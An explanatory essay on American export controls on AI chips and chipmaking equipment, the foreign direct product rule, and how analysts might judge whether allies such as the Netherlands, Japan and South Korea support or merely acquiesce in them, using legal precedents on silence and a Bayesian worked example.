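# How US allies respond to American export controls on AI chips, and how to tell acquiescence from support

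## What the United States restricts and why it needs its allies

Export controls require firms to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from getting the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. American companies design most of these chips, but companies in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do much of the work of making them. The controls therefore work only as long as other governments restrict their own firms or let American rules apply to them. Those governments have done some of each, and have mostly said little in public about why.

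### Chips, machines and the case for restricting them

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H200 is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers. Training the most capable models, known in the industry as frontier models, takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes still more. A developer with fewer or slower chips has to train smaller models or wait longer for results.

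BIS classifies these chips largely by speed. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS also considers memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data. Since December 2024, it has separately controlled high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data to an AI processor.

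Chipmaking equipment includes lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light, and tools that etch the silicon, deposit thin films on it and inspect the result. The two main types of lithography are deep ultraviolet (DUV) and the more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Limits on equipment are a longer-term measure than limits on chips, because a country that cannot buy the chips may still learn to make them if it can buy the tools.

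American officials justify the controls on military grounds and as a way to keep the US lead in AI. They argue that because China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian firms and the armed forces to share technology, even a commercial AI chip or lithography tool could end up strengthening the People's Liberation Army. Robert Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, reports this argument in a 2026 article on export controls in the G7. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead and would not let China catch up. Her remark appears in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Because the leading AI companies are mostly American, an ally can share the military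 concern without having a stake in preserving the US lead.

How well the controls work is debatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, and R1 was so much better than analysts had expected that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 per cent in a day. But, as CSIS points out, the United States did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, so R1 is weak evidence about what a Chinese developer can do without such chips.

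### Four kinds of control

Most of the rules require exporters to get a licence from BIS. BIS often applies a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. CSIS divides the American controls on AI and chips into four kinds, according to what triggers the licence requirement.

Item-based controls apply to items on a list. In October 2022 BIS added four entries to its Commerce Control List for high-performance chips and related equipment and software. Anyone sending these items to China now needs a licence.

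The United States restricts exports to particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The list includes the electronics company Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura.

End-use controls cover goods that appear on no control list. An ordinary vacuum pump normally needs no export licence, but the October 2022 rules require one if the exporter knows that a Chinese plant will use the pump to make advanced chips. BIS initially defined advanced chips as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with at least 128 layers. It has changed the definition twice since.

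Controls on services restrict what people do, regardless of the goods they handle. An American engineer who helps a Chinese plant produce advanced chips needs a licence even if all the plant's machines are wholly foreign. Before 2022, BIS applied this kind of rule only to work on weapons of mass destruction. It extended the rule to chips by reasoning that help with advanced chipmaking could amount to support for such weapons, a judgement that CSIS calls novel.

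### How the foreign direct product rule reaches a foreign machine

Without the foreign direct product rule, these controls would not cover most goods that foreign companies make in their own countries. The rule extends the controls to many of those goods. It is extraterritorial, meaning that one country applies it to conduct or firms in another. Suppose a South Korean company designs a machine for depositing thin films on silicon and builds it in its own factory, and a chip plant in China wants to buy it.

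1. The machine contains a controller, and in the controller sits a small chip that an American company designed.
2. BIS counts that chip as American in origin. The designer's nationality hardly matters, in fact, because BIS also counts any chip that a factory made with American equipment, and nearly every chip factory has some.
3. Under the December 2024 version of the rule, foreign chipmaking equipment that contains "any amount" of such chips falls under American jurisdiction. One chip worth a few dollars is enough.
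4. The destination then decides whether the rule bites. The same machine could go to a plant in South Korea without difficulty, but a sale to an advanced plant in China sets off the licence requirement.
5. The South Korean company must apply to BIS, and BIS may refuse, although the machine would travel from South Korea to China and never touch American soil.

According to CSIS, step two makes practically every chip in the world count as American for this purpose. The December 2024 rule exempted equipment from a list of countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so it affects some allies more than others. BIS has widened the foreign direct product rule with each round of controls because Chinese firms had been getting restricted equipment and spare parts from American companies through partners abroad. CSIS says the wider rule closes this gap "at least in theory". Enforcement still depends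 on foreign companies' records and foreign governments' cooperation.

The same logic covers AI chips themselves. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it revised its regulations in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### American policy from 2022 to 2026

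BIS issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, without prior agreement from allies. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers, and BIS later conceded that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS therefore widened the controls in October 2023, partly by adding a performance density test meant to catch chips designed to fall just under the old limits. On 2 December 2024 it added 140 companies to the Entity List, restricted high-bandwidth memory and extended the foreign direct product rule to the machine in the example above.

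The second Trump administration both tightened and loosened export controls. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme it had inherited. In April 2025 it halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the limits on exports to China, and it reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Rogowsky describes a similar reversal on chip-design software. BIS imposed a licence requirement in May and withdrew it in July, in response to China's agreement to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.

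A larger concession followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. BIS turned this into a rule in January 2026. In November 2026 BIS moved the other way, limiting Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Congress has also pushed for tighter limits. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. On 8 December 2026, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text of the annual defence bill, which the House had yet to vote on, contained three chip-related measures.

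### What China may buy in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) governs chip exports. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Faster chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial, and the rule did not change the controls on chipmaking equipment.

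The easier review comes with heavy conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The easier review also applies only to exports from the United States. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, before going on to China.

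Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips on these terms and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The tables behind those figures date from May 2026 and are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, has also been restricting imports. The first H200s entered under Chinese import licences only in August, and James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

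Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them but did not say why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American law still allows H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers, but at last report Nvidia was not shipping any.

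### The supply chain and the problem of backfilling

American power over the AI chip trade is strongest in chip design and weaker further down the supply chain. The table lists the main foreign links in that chain and the suppliers outside China that could replace them.

| Country | What its firms supply | Main alternatives outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines (ASML) | None for EUV; Nikon and Canon of Japan for some DUV |
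| Germany | Optics for ASML's machines (Zeiss) | None for EUV |
| Japan | Tools for coating, etching and cleaning silicon (Tokyo Electron, Screen) | Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, for many tools |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Micron of the United States |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of advanced chips (TSMC) | Samsung; Intel of the United States |

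Washington needs these countries for two reasons. Where a foreign firm has no rival, as with ASML in EUV, there is no American product to withhold, so only a restriction on the foreign firm will work. Where American and foreign firms compete, a foreign firm can sell what an American firm no longer may, which is known as backfilling. If BIS stops Lam Research from selling an etching tool to a Chinese plant and Tokyo Electron supplies a similar one, the plant loses little. Lam loses the revenue, and Tokyo Electron gains a customer it will not want to give up.

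BIS makes some allowance for this in its regulations, which provide for case-by-case review of an American product when a foreign one does the same job and needs no American licence. An American official told Reuters after the October 2022 rules that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure" China could not get the same goods from Japanese, South Korean or European firms.

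The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, is of little help. It works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Adding an item to the list can take up to three years, and the founding document rules out controls aimed at any one state. Allied restrictions therefore depend on each country's national law. CSIS found that allies generally lack an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule and have much weaker controls on particular buyers, but that most can add chips and chipmaking equipment to their national control lists if they choose. When an ally lacks a restriction, the reason is therefore often a lack of will or enforcement staff, and seldom only a lack of legal authority.

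When an ally does not act, the United States can still try to restrict that ally's firms directly through the foreign direct product rule. Trade figures would look the same whether Seoul or BIS refused a licence to export a South Korean machine to China.

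## What separates support from acquiescence, and what silence can show

If Seoul, rather than BIS, refuses the licence for the South Korean machine, officials there may believe that the machine would help the Chinese military, or they may only fear what Washington would do if they allowed the export. The Chinese plant goes without the machine either way, at least for now. The motive starts to matter when circumstances change, for instance when a new American administration loses interest, or when a trader offers the machine through a third country and somebody has to investigate. A government that wanted the restriction then has a reason to act, while one that gave in to pressure has a reason to do the minimum.

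### What a government would do if the pressure stopped

A government supports a restriction if it restricts exports for its own reasons and would keep doing so if American pressure ended. It acquiesces if it restricts exports, or lets American rules bind its firms, only because refusing would leave it worse off. Applying either definition requires judging what the government would do in hypothetical circumstances, and the answer depends on the details one assumes.

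Pressure includes rewards as well as threats. Washington can threaten tariffs or apply the foreign direct product rule to a country's firms, and it can offer exemptions from that rule. Even a loyal ally is acquiescing if it restricts exports purely to earn American goodwill, with no view on whether the machines are dangerous, because it would stop once that goodwill no longer depended on the restrictions.

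The thought experiment should assume that America still restricts its own companies. A government may sincerely want to keep etching tools out of China but see no point in restricting them alone, because the American company Lam Research would fill the orders. If the government dropped its controls after Washington dropped its own, that might be the only reason, so the decision wouldn't show that it had never cared about keeping the tools out of China.

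A government that has its own reasons for a control but also feels American pressure is a supporter if those reasons would be enough without the pressure. The same government may support one control and only acquiesce in another. For example, it may want EUV machines kept out of China but think that limits on servicing older machines go too far. Ministries also disagree. If a defence ministry wants a rule that the economics ministry merely tolerates, whether the government counts as a supporter depends on which ministry would win the argument if Washington stayed out of it.

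Silence is a lack of evidence about a government's view, not a midpoint between support and acquiescence. A government that has taken no public position may be enthusiastic, resentful or uninterested.

### The aim and the method

People who ask whether an ally "supports American export controls" often combine two separate questions. One is whether its government shares the aim of keeping advanced chips and tools from China's military. The other is whether it consents to the method of applying American rules to companies on its own territory.

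Many governments could agree that a Chinese plant with military customers should not have a certain tool, and still object when an official in Washington decides what a company in their own country may sell. Such a government has a motive to pass its own law, because BIS may leave the decision to the national ministry if there is a national licence requirement. This makes a new national law hard to interpret. The government may have wanted the restriction, or it may have legislated because that was the easiest way to keep BIS out.

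Conversely, a government with no strong view about the Chinese military might find the American method convenient, because it need not legislate and can tell Beijing that it has no choice.

An ally might share the military concern but have no stake in the US lead in AI. It could then support a ban on tools for a plant that supplies the People's Liberation Army, but only acquiesce in limits on chips for a Chinese shopping site.

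### Compliance with easy demands

Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, and an ally's compliance with the rules is not enough to show that it supports them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, explained what is wrong with a similar inference about treaties. Scholars they call the managerial school had found that states mostly keep their agreements without much enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion, because states choose which agreements to make and rarely negotiate ones that they will keep breaking.

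Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt the school orchestra. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes by either orchestra and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, and a count of mistakes doesn't measure the difficulty of the programme.

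For treaties, the counterpart of difficulty is depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating that counterfactual from the situation when the states signed, or from the trend before that, but admit that either estimate is crude. In a simple model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each is tempted to cheat, and each can punish the other by going back to high tariffs for a time. The threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

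The reasoning applies to export controls, but those figures don't, because they come from an invented tariff game between equals, and in export controls one side makes most of the demands. Suppose a country's firms sell China a hundred machines a year. If Washington asks the country to restrict a model that accounts for one of them, it will probably agree whatever it thinks of the policy. If it agreed to restrict a model that accounts for forty, it would be giving up substantial sales, and an observer could learn more about whether it supports the policy.

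A government under enough pressure will accept even a costly restriction, as the tariff model predicts, so cost alone does not distinguish support from acquiescence. Nor does a small change from past behaviour always mean that Washington asked for little, because a government that already wanted the restriction would not have to change its plans. The strongest evidence of support is a country keeping a restriction that costs it a good deal in lost sales, even though dropping it would bring little punishment.

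### When courts treat silence as consent

International lawyers have their own rules for when a state's silence counts as consent, and they call such silence acquiescence. A government that acquiesces in the political sense defined above may not have consented to anything.

The best-known case is the International Court of Justice's *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962). In 1904 Siam, now Thailand, agreed with France, which then controlled Cambodia, that part of their frontier should follow a watershed. Siam lacked the means to map the area, so it asked French officers to do it. Their 1907 map put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side. France allocated fifty sets of the maps to the Siamese government, which raised no objection. Thailand later argued that the line on the map departed from the true watershed, and that it could not lose the temple merely by failing to object. The Court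 held that if Siam had a serious complaint, the circumstances "called for some reaction, within a reasonable period", and that Siam had acquiesced by not reacting for many years.

In the Gulf of Maine case, by contrast, a chamber of the same court found that the United States had not acquiesced by staying silent. From 1964 Canada issued permits for oil and gas exploration on its side of a median line across Georges Bank, a shallow area of the Atlantic. Washington did not propose talks about the boundary until May 1968, and did not refuse to recognise the permits until November 1969. Canada took this as tacit acceptance of the median line. The International Court of Justice (1984) defined acquiescence as tacit recognition, shown by conduct "which the other party may interpret as consent". The chamber found that the United States had shown "a certain imprudence" in keeping quiet, but the silence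 was brief. The United States had also issued its own permits beyond the median line, which suggested that it did not accept the line. Canada also relied on a 1965 letter in which an official of the US Bureau of Land Management discussed where the median line ran. The chamber refused to treat a technical letter from an official without authority over boundaries as the position of the American government. Similarly, a licensing official's statements about export controls may not represent an ally's position.

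Courts look at the circumstances to decide whether silence counts as acceptance, and they set no fixed period. The length of the silence does not explain why the cases came out differently. Azaria (2024), in *State Silence as Acceptance*, reads the Preah Vihear judgment as treating two years of silence as enough, while almost five years were too few in the Gulf of Maine case. In a 2008 case between Malaysia and Singapore, the Court relied on almost thirty years of silence.

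In 2018, the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, set out the main conditions for treating silence as acceptance. They apply to customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Conclusion 10(3), in the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), says that failure to react over time may serve as evidence of such acceptance if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* explains that a practice may call for a reaction when it affects a state's interests or rights, usually for the worse. A state is in a position to react when it knows of the practice and has had enough time and ability to respond. Even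 then, its inaction may have another explanation.

Allied silence about the foreign direct product rule may not amount to acquiescence, even though it appears to meet these conditions. BIS publishes the rule, the rule restricts allied companies directly, and allied governments have had years to respond. But Azaria adds that a legal claim calls for a reaction only if it is definite and the claimant maintains it consistently, and BIS has rewritten its rule repeatedly. A request that an ally adopt its own controls is a political demand and asserts no legal right. A state can also protest privately. Washington objected in November 1969 in a diplomatic note to Canada, which an outsider who followed only public statements could easily have missed.

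Research on the use of force gives further reason for caution about reading silence as support. States that claim to act in self-defence report to the UN Security Council, and other states usually say nothing in response. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) defines silence as the lack of a publicly discernible response, so a private protest would still count as silence. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no amount of silence has clear legal force, partly because some governments may not know about the reports in time to answer them. They also found that scholars who rely on silence mostly use it to argue for fairly wide rights to use force. Officials in Washington who want wider export controls could have a similar bias, because they have an incentive to count a quiet ally as a willing one.

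### Why the legal test is only an analogy

A judge considering a government's silence asks whether other states were entitled to rely on it, while an analyst of export controls asks what that government would do if Washington stopped pressing it. A government can regard the foreign direct product rule as lawful and still want BIS to repeal it.

As Azaria argues, silence has no legal meaning by default, and when courts presume that a silent state accepted a claim, they know they will sometimes be wrong. They accept these errors because states need stable boundaries and predictable legal relations. Courts also have to decide the case in front of them, whereas an analyst gains nothing from false certainty and can say that the evidence is insufficient.

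The biggest difference concerns fear. Azaria points out that Siam was trying to avoid subjugation when France sent it the maps, and that the Court did not expressly consider Siam's economic or technical weakness. Siam may have kept quiet because it agreed with the map, overlooked the error or did not want to quarrel with France. The reason did not matter to the legal result, but the difference between support and acquiescence depends almost entirely on it.

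The two provisos in conclusion 10(3) still help rule out silences that show nothing. If a government's firms make nothing that a rule covers, or if the rule came out last week, its silence is not evidence of its position. If a government has both a reason and an opportunity to speak, its silence might be evidence, but one still has to ask what consequences it would have faced for speaking.

### Reasons to say nothing, or something untrue

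Governments can also mislead by what they say. The economist Timur Kuran studies this behaviour in individuals and calls it preference falsification. In a passage from his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* that appears in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines it as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one a person would express without social pressure. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence*, he gave an example from Turkey, where state agencies refused to hire women who wore headscarves. Some people could see that the resentment would one day explode, but they kept quiet because opposing the measure would have made them look anti-Western.

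A government's "private preference" may be no more than the current balance between its ministries, but Kuran's point still applies. An ally of the United States faces pressure from two directions, so it has a motive to exaggerate its agreement when Washington is listening and its reluctance when Beijing is. Even a government that supports the controls may find it useful to claim that the Americans forced it to adopt them. National pride can also lead an unwilling government to present a restriction as its own idea. So neither a complaint about American bullying nor a statement about national security is good evidence by itself of whether an ally supports the controls.

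Azaria mentions some general reasons for silence, such as a state wanting to keep its options open, or expecting diplomatic or economic gains from saying nothing or losses from speaking. The table extends this idea to export controls and lists possible motives. An opponent here is a government that would rather not have the restriction, whether or not it complies. Showing that a particular government has one of these motives requires separate evidence.

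| Reason for silence | Why a supporter might say nothing | Why an opponent might say nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of Chinese retaliation | Beijing could punish its exporters for an open endorsement | It complies anyway, and publicity could bring the same punishment |
| Fear of American retaliation | It shares the aim but dislikes the method, and criticism could cost it an exemption | Washington could answer an objection with tariffs or direct control of its firms |
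| Private negotiation | It hopes to improve the rules quietly | It hopes to weaken or delay them quietly |
| Domestic politics | Companies and workers with Chinese customers would complain | Voters or coalition partners who worry about China would complain |
| No stake | Its firms sell nothing that the rule covers | Its firms sell nothing that the rule covers |

Private negotiation is particularly hard for outsiders to interpret, because it can leave an agreement in force whose terms they cannot read. One example is the undisclosed understanding that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached in January 2023.

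### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

Judges have sometimes asked how likely a state would have been to stay silent if it had objected. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which Azaria discusses, the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether a state could prosecute someone on a foreign-flagged ship over a collision at sea. The judges noted that France and Germany had not protested when Italian and Belgian courts did this in earlier cases. They thought it hardly probable that both governments would have kept quiet if they had believed the prosecutions were unlawful.

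Bayes' rule makes that reasoning exact. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a government supports a restriction divided by the probability that it acquiesces:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | support) / P(evidence | acquiescence)

The prior odds are an observer's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(evidence | support) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the government is a supporter. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours support. If supporters and acquiescers would behave the same way, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing.

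The probabilities in this example are invented. An observer starts with even odds that a government supports a restriction rather than acquiesces in it. The government says nothing about the restriction in public. Since the reasons in the table apply to both kinds of government, the observer guesses that a supporter would stay silent with probability 0.8 and an acquiescer with probability 0.7. Because the starting odds were even, the new odds of support are 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14 to 1. The silence therefore raises the probability of support from 50 to 53 per cent.

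Suppose instead that the government uses its own law to prosecute a company for an illegal shipment. Prosecutions take investigators and court time, and they embarrass a domestic firm. The observer guesses that a supporter would prosecute with probability 0.4 and an acquiescer with probability 0.1. The ratio of the two is 4, so the probability of support rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability if the government supports | Probability if it acquiesces | Likelihood ratio | Probability of support, from even odds |
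|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public silence | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
| A prosecution under its own law | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
| No prosecution | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 40% |

The last row follows from the one before it. If a prosecution is evidence of support, the absence of one must be evidence against support. It is weaker evidence, though, because even most supporters in the example bring no case.

The calculation assumes that support and acquiescence are the only possibilities, which leaves out governments that are divided or have no view. It also assumes even prior odds. An observer who began with a 20 per cent probability of support would reach only 50 per cent after the prosecution, and 22 per cent after the silence. The assumed probability that an acquiescer would prosecute matters just as much. If Washington had supplied the evidence and demanded a trial, that probability might be 0.3,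 and the prosecution would raise the estimate from 50 to only 57 per cent. Different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, which an observer has to allow for before choosing the numbers.

Multiplying the ratios for silence and prosecution gives 82 per cent. This assumes that the two are independent, meaning that among supporters, and likewise among acquiescers, one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Further months of silence add very little, because a government that kept quiet in January out of fear of Beijing probably kept quiet in February for the same reason. An observer who treated ten silent months as independent evidence would raise 1.14 to the tenth power and reach 79 per cent, almost as much as from a prosecution.

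## How a government's commitment can be measured

To put numbers into the odds formula, an observer needs evidence that is more likely to come from a government that supports the controls than from one that acquiesces, or the reverse. There are seven kinds: formal agreements, the scope and timing of national law, licensing decisions, whether the controls cover servicing and named buyers, enforcement, trade and sales figures, and how a government behaves when American pressure changes. Joint statements and published laws are the easiest to find, but a reluctant government can produce them too.

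### Agreements and joint statements

A government that signs an agreement stakes some of its reputation, but how much depends on what it has promised. At Camp David in 2023, South Korea joined Japan and the United States in a pact to cooperate on technology and economic security. In December 2024 BIS nonetheless decided that South Korea had no controls equivalent to the American ones, and extended the foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. A government can keep a general promise to cooperate without controlling exports of etching tools. The statement that President Trump and Prime Minister Ishiba of Japan issued in February 2025 was similarly loose, promising further discussions about aligning export control policies.

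An observer who counts only public commitments will underrate governments that cooperate discreetly, as the Netherlands and Japan have. The US-Dutch-Japanese understanding of January 2023 was undisclosed, so outsiders have to infer its depth from the laws that followed. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, describes the Dutch and Japanese restrictions as significant but often discreet, because both governments wanted to limit Chinese retaliation.

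### What a law covers and when it arrived

National law is better evidence, because it binds domestic firms that would rather sell. It can be especially informative when it predates the American controls, because it cannot then be a response to them. In 2002, Taiwan issued guidelines limiting its chipmakers' investments in mainland China, twenty years before the American controls that began in October 2022. But the guidelines cover investment, so they are weak evidence of whether Taipei would also choose to restrict chip exports.

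A law that follows an American request is harder to interpret. Germany added equipment for etching and wafer inspection to its national control list in July 2024. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston 2025), a CSIS comparison of allied export control laws, reports that German officials said the purpose was to align with the American controls. Governments that support the controls and governments that only acquiesce would both align, so departures from the American list are more informative. If a government controls a machine that Washington has not asked about, it probably has its own reason. If it leaves out the machine that earns its exporters the most, it may be reluctant, or it may have concluded that the machine is harmless.

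The delay between announcement and enforcement is also an ambiguous sign of commitment. The Netherlands and Japan both announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Officials may have needed the time to draft rules and consult companies, or they may have wanted to let exporters fill their orders first. Comparing the delay with the time the same ministry usually takes to issue technical regulations would help distinguish these explanations.

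The Dutch and Japanese controls are also country-neutral, and in March 2023 Japan's trade minister denied having any particular country in mind. This is weak evidence of reluctance. Naming China invites retaliation, and German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany's system allows restrictions on a single country only through sanctions. A licence requirement that never mentions China can still stop every sale to China if officials refuse every application. Allen and Goldston object that only China-wide controls will work, because Chinese military buyers use civilian shell companies. They may be right, but a government can choose ineffective controls and still sincerely want them to work.

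### Cannot or will not

When an ally has not controlled an item, an observer has to find out whether the ally could have done so. Allen and Goldston identify three elements of an effective control: authority (the legal power), capacity (money, staff and technology for enforcement) and will. The table summarizes their findings on authority as of March 2025.

| Government | Can it control equipment outside the international lists? | Can it restrict named buyers? | Uses that trigger controls on unlisted goods |
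|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance |
| Germany | Yes, under Article 9 and its own trade law | Only through sanctions | As in the Netherlands |
| Japan | Yes, under Article 48 of its foreign trade act | Yes, mainly buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
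| South Korea | Potentially, since August 2024, if it acts with a group of other countries | Yes, on the basis of UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes, with 12 categories of equipment restricted specifically for China | Yes, through its own entity list | Weapons of mass destruction |

South Korea is the one clear example of a government that lacked the legal power to act. Until August 2024 its trade ministry could require licences only for goods on the lists of the four international export control regimes, which work by consensus. The lack of a South Korean control on etching tools in 2023 was therefore weak evidence of reluctance, although the legislature could have changed the law sooner. The amended law also allows controls that follow "equivalent" multilateral cooperation. By March 2025 Seoul had not used this power to join the Dutch and Japanese restrictions,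 and the old law could no longer explain its inaction.

Benson and Linafelter make a much stronger claim, that the Dutch and Japanese governments "cannot apply unilateral controls" on items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. This is wrong as a statement of law, because both governments have done it. The Dutch regulation of June 2023 cites Article 9, which lets EU members control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment under Article 48, which covers exports that would obstruct international peace and security. Both governments have since added more items.

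Benson and Linafelter are more convincing when they say that the Dutch and Japanese governments prefer multilateral agreements, and that meeting all the demands of the MATCH Act would take a lot of legislative work. The two governments can add a new lithography machine to their export control lists, but they probably could not copy the whole American system, including the foreign direct product rule, without new laws.

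The limits of a legal power also depend on how a government interprets it. All the allies except Taiwan can restrict services that help with weapons of mass destruction, but unlike BIS, they do not count help with advanced chipmaking as such a service. Allen and Goldston call the EU members' narrower interpretation a political choice. That seems a little hasty, since a court might not accept that a repair engineer at a chip plant is helping to build weapons of mass destruction. But allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, their governments used existing powers to impose restrictions they had thought would need new legislation. An ally's claim that it lacks the power to restrict exports to China can therefore be checked against what it did to Russia.

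An ally with the power and staff to impose controls may still refuse because it disagrees with them, and better legal drafting in the Netherlands or South Korea would not resolve that disagreement. Former American officials quoted by Allen and Goldston said that allied governments do not see the security justification for the China controls.

### How officials decide applications

A licence requirement does not by itself stop exports. The European Union can oblige its members to require licences for listed goods, but a national government may approve every application it receives. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan, unlike BIS, would not apply a presumption of denial to its new equipment controls. Two countries could therefore have the same control list and very different exports. Pryor's *Beyond Economics and Security*, a dissertation on export controls in advanced countries, focuses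 on the routine bureaucratic work of licensing, since even close allies may handle applications differently.

The stricter of two countries can have the lower refusal rate, because exporters may not apply for licences they expect officials to refuse. In an invented example, Chinese plants want to buy 100 machines from each country. In the first, exporters expect to get licences, so they apply for all 100 and officials refuse 20. In the second, exporters know that officials turn down any machine for an advanced plant, so they apply for only 40 and officials refuse 2. The refusal rate is 20 per cent in the first country and 5 per cent in the second, but the second has kept 62 machines out of China and the first only 20.

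Some governments publish part of the record. The Dutch foreign ministry regularly updates a report on exports of dual-use goods, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), which tracks export control news. Even a complete list of decisions would omit sales that companies never attempted. An observer would have to ask about those sales from exporters, who have reasons to exaggerate how much business they have lost.

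### Servicing and named buyers

A ban on sales affects only future machines, while limits on servicing affect machines that Chinese plants already own. Toolmakers train their customers' staff, help plan factories, and install and repair equipment, as Gregory Allen explains in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Limits on servicing therefore cut into a large business that toolmakers already have. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, such limits are deeper cooperation than a ban on a model that China has not yet bought.

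Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the Commerce Department, pointed out gaps in the trilateral deal in testimony to the US Senate in February 2023. The deal did not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, and it did not restrict sales to named buyers. It also lacked specific controls on supplying China's own toolmakers. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore keep selling goods and services that their American competitors could not. Since the three governments negotiated the deal together, the gaps may show where the Dutch and Japanese governments stopped agreeing with Washington. They may also reflect the legal limits in the table.

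The number of names on a government's list of restricted buyers is not a very useful measure of its commitment. Listing one major chipmaker would matter more to exporters than listing hundreds of small trading companies that never buy equipment. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter reports that Japan added 42 organisations to its list in January 2025 and Taiwan added 279 to its own that September. Allen and Goldston found in March 2025 that no ally had publicly restricted China's AI and chip companies by name in the way the United States had.

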